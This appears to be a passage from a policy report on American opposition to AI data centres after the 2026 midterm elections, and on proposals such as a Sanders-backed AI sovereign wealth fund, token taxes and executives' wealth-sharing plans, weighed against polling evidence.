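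These sums overstate what the industry has lost. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer that gives up on one town can build in the next. Developers also propose more sites than they intend to use. But finding another site may be getting harder. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments that restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, including New York, which has a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres.

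### The reasons opponents give

Most of the stated objections to data centres concern their local effects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years. Voters worry most about electricity prices, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a projection that household electricity rates in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, will rise by up to 25% by 2030.

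Other objections are about who profits. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an ad accusing Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes the November elections as a fight against "tech oligarchs", though that is a journalist's interpretation of the votes.

The two kinds of objection are hard to separate when a town gives a developer a tax break. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026) that builders received tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity, which left people feeling that the companies had "worked the system". People may mind paying an extra $30 a month much more if they think the money subsidises a rich company.

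Some opponents mainly want a say in local development. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names local control among voters' concerns, and one Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. This complaint is about procedural fairness and could persist even if the developer paid for everything.

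People may also choose their stated reasons tactically. A planning board can reject a project because it is too noisy but not because its owner is too rich, so campaigners have reason to talk about noise even if the owner's wealth bothers them more. Candidates have the opposite incentive, because attacking billionaires appeals to audiences more than discussing cooling systems does.

### Votes on data centres alone

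On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. Restrictions won in all but one of them by Trapnell's count, and in all but two by Reason's. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) counted 47 measures in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for a media group that campaigns against corporate power. They found that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast favoured some restriction.

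That is close to the 72% who told ABC News they would oppose a data centre in their community, so the respondents apparently meant what they said. But the voters were not typical of the country, because measures mostly reach the ballot in places where people are already arguing about data centres. These measures averaged fewer than 6,000 votes each, and some were only advisory.

The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while several other towns in the state banned them all. A limit on electricity use suggests worry about the grid more than resentment of the owners, although in practice only large companies build at that scale.

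### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Most of the politicians who changed position became more hostile to data centres. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley had opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and he won the governorship. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed, and he lost to Brown. President Trump was the main exception. He wrote in August that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should turn data centres away.

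Of the 34 governors whose wins the Associated Press had called, 32 favoured tighter rules for data centres and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Democrats also won control of Congress, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the issue some of the credit. Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner since 1986. He said his promise to fight data centres had been critical because ranchers feared for their water.

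The national evidence is weaker than these stories suggest. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, but in an NBC News poll in October only 3% named them as the country's most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Democrats would therefore probably have done well even if nobody had mentioned AI.

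Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it went to press as "AI boosters". That count means little without the figure for Republicans who kept their seats, because Republicans in Congress generally lean towards supporting data centres. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 boosters on average.

Individual races are also hard to interpret. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator whom her ads called "Data Center Darline". The same ads accused the senator of serving Trump and neglecting the cost of living, and any of these charges could have influenced voters.

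Reason also cites an analysis, posted on X, in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their ads did worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that many Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Or Democrats may have run such ads mostly in districts that were hard to win. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) notes that pro-AI super PACs struggled too, so neither side clearly benefited from its spending. A better test would compare how votes shifted in counties where a developer had proposed a data centre with how they shifted in similar counties without a proposal.

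### Boycotts, strikes, boos and violence

Boycotts have done little visible damage. When the language-learning company Duolingo announced in 2025 that it would be "AI-first", angry users publicly deleted the app, but that summer it still had about 40% more daily users than a year earlier.

Workers have had more success where they had a union. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, with AI as one of several issues, and won a rule that studios can't make them use AI. They were protecting their jobs, pay and credit, so fear for their livelihoods explains the strike at least as well as resentment of AI's owners does.

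Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a graduation crowd in Florida booed a property executive who called AI the next Industrial Revolution. Graduates have good reason to worry about entry-level jobs, and that may explain the booing, but nobody asked the crowd for its reasons.

Two attacks in April 2026 drew wide attention. On 7 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data-centre project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt. The New Republic reported later that month that police had made no arrest. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested the 20-year-old whom Sun describes, whose manifesto about the risk of extinction also advocated killing AI executives. His main stated motive was concern about extinction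 rather than inequality, and the Indianapolis note gave no reason. The actions of two attackers also don't show what millions of people think.

### Similar disputes in other countries

Data centres caused disputes abroad before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. Meta planned a huge data centre on farmland in the Dutch town of Zeewolde. Opponents objected to losing the land and to one foreign company using so much renewable electricity. A local party that opposed the project came first in the March 2022 council election, and Meta dropped the plan later that year.

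Residents of Cerrillos, in greater Santiago, Chile, began campaigning in 2019 against a Google data centre that would have drawn heavily on local groundwater during a long drought. An environmental court partly revoked the permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with a design that used far less water.

People in Latin America view AI more favourably than people in the United States do, yet residents there have fought data centres too, so such opposition evidently doesn't require general hostility to AI. Some of the American opposition probably also has little to do with AI. But the Dutch complaint about renewable electricity was partly about who benefits, so it combined concerns about the burdens of data centres with concerns about fairness.

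### Why people keep using what they oppose

The number of Americans using AI grew by about a sixth between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, while Quinnipiac's polls showed opinion of AI getting worse.

Many AI users must also oppose local data centres. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans called AI good for them personally and 72% opposed a data centre in their community, so at least 22% hold both views.

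Wilkins notes that Americans' hostility to AI and their self-reported knowledge of it have both risen, and suggests that they like AI less as they learn more about it. But both could have risen without one causing the other, and in Haslberger and colleagues' experiment people liked AI more after using it.

A person can use AI and oppose the industry without being a hypocrite. If a copywriter cancels her $20 subscription, she loses a useful tool that her competitors still have, and the industry loses almost nothing. She may reasonably keep paying and vote for rules that bind everyone, just as a driver can vote for a tax on traffic. Other people use AI because their employer requires it, so their use doesn't show that they approve of it or even find it helpful.

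Chatbot users also lose little by voting against a local data centre. The copywriter's chatbot runs on computers somewhere else, and will keep working if her town bans data centres. The local votes therefore show that people will refuse to host the industry, but not that they would give up its products to stop it. A vote on a measure that made chatbots noticeably more expensive would be a harder test of their opposition.

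### Whether unfairness explains the behaviour

Concern about local effects explains the data-centre disputes better than a sense of unfairness does. Opponents mostly talk about bills, water and noise, and people fought data centres for similar reasons before ChatGPT existed and in countries where AI is popular. A sense of unfairness probably adds to the anger, especially over tax breaks, and may help explain why most Americans oppose data centres even in other people's towns.

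Fear for jobs explains little of this opposition, since blocking a building in Ohio would not save a translator's job there. It more plausibly explains the screenwriters' strike and perhaps the booing. Fear of losing control of AI seems to have motivated the attack on Altman's house, and many peaceful people share that fear. In a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

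Votes, protests and local disputes confirm that much of the hostility in surveys is real, but they don't favour unfairness over other explanations for it. Towns' responses to developers' offers could reveal more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to subsidise electricity rates and limit water use where it builds, and OpenAI announced commitments of its own two days after the midterms. If towns accept data centres once developers reliably offset the local burdens, those burdens were the main problem. If they accept only when residents also get a share of the profits, unfairness mattered too, although some residents would simply want the money. A town that refused both offers might still agree if its residents could decide how the data centre operated, which would suggest that they had objected mainly to having no say.

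## Proposals to share the gains, and public support for them

Cheaper electricity for a town that accepts a data centre doesn't help people elsewhere. Politicians and AI executives have proposed sharing the gains more broadly, mostly by paying people money. Fewer proposals would give the public part ownership of AI companies, and fewer still would change who decides how AI develops.

| Proposal | What people would get | Who would own the companies | Who would control them |
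|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | About $1,000 a year each at first | A public fund would own half | A federal commission would cast half of the votes |
| Altman's 5% stake | At most about $100 a year each | A public fund would own 5% | Probably no change |
| Musk's "universal high income" | Cheques of an unstated size | No change | No change |
| Universal basic compute | Use of AI systems | No change | No change |
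| Windfall pledges | Part of any enormous profits | No change | No change |
| Taxes on AI | Whatever the government does with the money | No change | No change |
| Competition policy | Lower prices | More owners | More companies |

### How the Sanders bill would work

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. A *sovereign wealth fund* is an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its citizens. Each large AI company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. An investor with 10 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. Whenever the company later issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would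 owe the Treasury another one.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, which is roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. It would cover data centres, computing equipment, robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so Nvidia and many smaller suppliers would have to pay it as well as AI developers. A company that crossed the $200 million threshold would go from owing nothing to owing half the company, which gives companies near the threshold a good reason to stop growing. Companies such as Google and Amazon would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses.

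The Treasury would receive shares of every class in proportion, including those with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%, and the fund would hold 50%, just short of a majority. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and it could win a vote with the help of a single small shareholder. The effect is less clear at Anthropic, where the trust and the founders each get their power from a special share.

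A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would draw up all the lists. The commission would also appoint representatives to company boards. These representatives could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

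The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *S 4825* (2026), lists no later action.

### What $7 trillion would pay for

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the United States more than $1,000. The sum is right:

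5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

But the bill would also use the same 5% to fund health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. Cheques of $1,000 would use up $340 billion, leaving about $10 billion, or $30 per person, before the fund's running costs. Sanders's office promises the services only "eventually", if AI companies keep growing. If the fund doubled to $14 trillion, it could pay the cheques and spend $360 billion on services, but Americans already spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care alone.

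If AI shares fell by 30%, the payout would drop to $245 billion, or about $720 each, with nothing left for services. The bill uses the fund's average value over the year, so if the fall came halfway through the year, people would get about $875 that year and $720 the next. Alaskans already live with payments that vary this much. Their dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. But Alaska's fund can invest in many industries, whereas this one would hold only AI companies. On the other hand, AI shares would probably be worth most if AI replaced a great many workers, so the payments might be largest when people most needed them.

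Finding the cash would be harder. Sanders told reporters it would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own only half of each company, so for it to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 share index pay in dividends.

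The fund could raise cash by selling shares instead. Roll Call reports that it wouldn't be allowed to, but the bill bars only payouts that *require* a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, think the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence (*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*). That seems optimistic. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in a decade, so the public would be trading control for income.

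Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the bubble burst, as Newsday reported. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who had come to rely on the cheques would be worse off. Savers with shares in these companies would also have lost half their stake at the start. A family of four with $20,000 of AI shares in a retirement account would lose about $10,000 at once and then receive about $4,000 a year, so it would come out ahead after two and a half years. The payments would never make up for the billions that founders would lose.

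### What AI executives propose

OpenAI published its own proposals in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describing them as "intentionally early and exploratory". *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) lists them as a public wealth fund for all citizens, a four-day week without a pay cut, higher taxes on capital gains, company profits and "sustained AI-driven returns", and possible taxes on automated labour. The fund would be less risky than Sanders's because it would invest in the wider economy as well as in AI companies, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI does not specify where the fund's money would come from. Salvaggio (2026) criticises the paper as a "policymercial" in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*.

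Altman told Sanders that he couldn't support 50%, Fortune (2026) reported. In July he was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026). Even if every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate did so, the public's shares would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would come to about $100 per person.

InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) describes a 2021 essay in which Altman proposed that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, and that every adult American receive cash and shares. At that rate, the original owners would hold less than half of a company after 28 years. The plan would therefore have taken more than Sanders's in the long run, but the votes would have gone to millions of individuals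 instead of a commission.

More recently Altman has favoured "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. A share that people could sell would be much like cash, but one they couldn't sell would be worth little to someone with no use for it, and half of American users value a month of AI at $11.48 or less. The supply of compute is also still small. The world's AI compute at the start of 2026, divided equally among everyone alive, would have given each person the use of an Nvidia H100 chip for less than three minutes a day.

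Musk wants the federal government to send out "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques, and argues that robots will produce so much that prices won't rise. This could work if the robots were producing that much before the cheques went out. Paying every American $50,000 a year now would cost $17 trillion, more than half of the country's output, and there wouldn't be enough extra goods for people to buy with the money.

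In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic recommends expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%, and considers basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity only if it reaches unprecedented levels. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund, but Anthropic had published that idea in a collection of proposals that it said did not necessarily represent its positions. Amodei has also argued that other rich people should back higher taxes on AI wealth out of self-interest, because they will otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob".

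In a windfall pledge, a company promises in advance to give away part of any profits above some very high level. If it pledged a fifth of its yearly profits above $200 billion, for example, it would give away $60 billion in a year when it earned $500 billion, and nothing in a year when it earned $150 billion. Signing such a pledge costs most companies little, because they will never earn that much, and the pledge works only if it is enforced. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, but it dropped the cap in 2025.

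### Taxes on AI and competition between companies

A tax can raise money without making the government a shareholder. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful uses, compensate people who bear its costs, and pay for oversight. They also see a political advantage, because the US Senate can pass major tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Virginia has already approved what they believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

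In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a surcharge that sellers would collect on each use of a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay 10%.

A 10% tax on AI would mostly discourage the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu. If a worker costs $20 an hour and an AI system that does the same job costs $19, the tax raises the system's cost to $20.90 and the employer keeps the worker. If the system costs $2, it costs only $2.20 after the tax and the employer still replaces the worker. But the tax also makes AI more expensive for a nurse or programmer who uses it to do a better job. Sellers in a competitive market will also pass most of the tax on to customers. A tax on economic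 rent would fall more on owners, though rent is hard to measure.

A token tax wouldn't raise much yet. Anthropic's sales are running at about $68 billion a year, so a 10% tax on them would raise $20 per American. Matching Sanders's $350 billion at that rate would take $3.5 trillion in taxable sales. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying any basic income to total output or capital. Otherwise, a payment that seems generous now would be a trivial share of income if the economy grew tenfold.

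Competition policy would lower prices and keep one or two companies from gaining control, but it wouldn't pay people directly. In Jackson and Kanik's model, it even hurts the workers AI can replace unless the government also redistributes income. Schneier on Security suggests that governments build their own models for private companies to compete against, citing Apertus, a Swiss public model. Apertus does well on transparency and copyright but can't match the best commercial models, so it probably puts little pressure on their prices.

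### Objections to public ownership

Critics of the Sanders bill see it as a seizure of private property. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Treating AI the same way requires accepting that the public has a claim on it because companies trained it on common knowledge. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes needn't be in cash, because the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. But an oyster packer who gave up some shells still ran his own business, so a court might view a tax of half a company's voting shares differently.

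The bill could also discourage investment. Suppose a new robotics company needs $600 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $1 billion, so it's worth funding. If investors had to give half of the company to the Treasury when it succeeded, their expected value would be $500 million, less than the $600 million they put in, and they wouldn't fund it. A tax that applied only to existing companies would avoid this, since the money in them is already spent, but investors would have to trust Congress never to repeat it.

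To stop companies from moving abroad, the bill would treat a company that relocated on paper as American if the same shareholders still owned most of it or managers ran it mainly from the United States. These rules would do little about entrepreneurs who start their companies in Toronto or Paris. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital for much the same reason.

Other critics worry about what politicians would do with their new power. DeHaven notes that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies and can prosecute them, and doubts that it could stay neutral if it also owned them. Schneier on Security similarly argues that the Norwegian state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission resembles the Federal Reserve, since the president could remove its members only for inefficiency,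 neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection would depend on courts continuing to uphold it.

Even a small voluntary stake would create the conflict of interest, because 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). But a 2% stake would give the government little power to restrain the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which companies pay Trump to hold off on regulation.

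Owning half of every competitor would also give the fund less reason to want them to compete. If Anthropic took $1 billion of profit from OpenAI by offering a better model, the fund's $500 million gain on Anthropic would be canceled by a $500 million loss on OpenAI. If both companies raised their prices, the fund would gain on both. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's representatives on every board have the same goals.

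### What the polls found

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69% of those asked supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64% among a random half of respondents, who saw a version of the question that named Sanders. That gap may be chance, because either figure could be off by 4 points. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

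Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports on a poll in which 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest respondents preferred public ownership, share transfers and investment in retraining and safety. Independents were less supportive than Republicans in this poll (57% and 62%) but much more supportive in Verasight's (77% and 59%), so it's hard to say how opinion differs by party.

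Both questions described a benefit without any cost. Verasight's didn't mention that the plan would halve savers' stakes in AI companies, give political appointees half of the votes, or perhaps discourage new companies. Just Capital in effect asked people whether they wanted to receive money. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that redistribution is more popular as a general idea than in its details. The polls show that the public is open to sharing AI's wealth, but they don't show that 69% would still support this bill after a campaign against it.

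A better method is to have people choose between whole packages of rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose rules that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that favoured innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. They preferred government to company control overall, though not clearly for AI in the workplace.

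None of these packages shared any money. Researchers could use the same design to vary the size of a yearly cheque, the tax that pays for it and who votes the public's shares. The results would show how much income people would give up for more control.

### Whether sharing the gains would reduce hostility

No study appears to have tested whether giving people a share of AI's profits, or even promising them one, makes them less hostile to AI. Public support for sharing the profits doesn't show that it would, because people can want a share of something they like, as Battiston and colleagues' experiment suggested.

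In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as risky were more likely to want it regulated, but trust in technology firms made no clear difference. This is a small hint that resentment of companies isn't the main problem. But wanting regulation isn't the same as hostility, and people who resent the companies' owners may want their money more than they want rules.

The size of the payment would surely matter. A graduate who can't find a $45,000 job won't feel much better about AI because of a $1,000 cheque, and $100 might seem insulting. A cheque that rose and fell with AI share prices would give people a reason to want the industry to succeed, but it could anger them when it shrank. Opinion in Alaska would be a useful comparison. If Alaskans liked the oil industry more after the large dividend of 2022 than after the much smaller one of 2023, that would suggest that payments can buy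 some goodwill.

People's reactions might also depend on who makes the offer. In Verasight's survey, only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies. People may be just as suspicious of a company that offers them shares. Sanders describes the smaller stakes that Altman and Trump have discussed as an attempt to "buy off the public".
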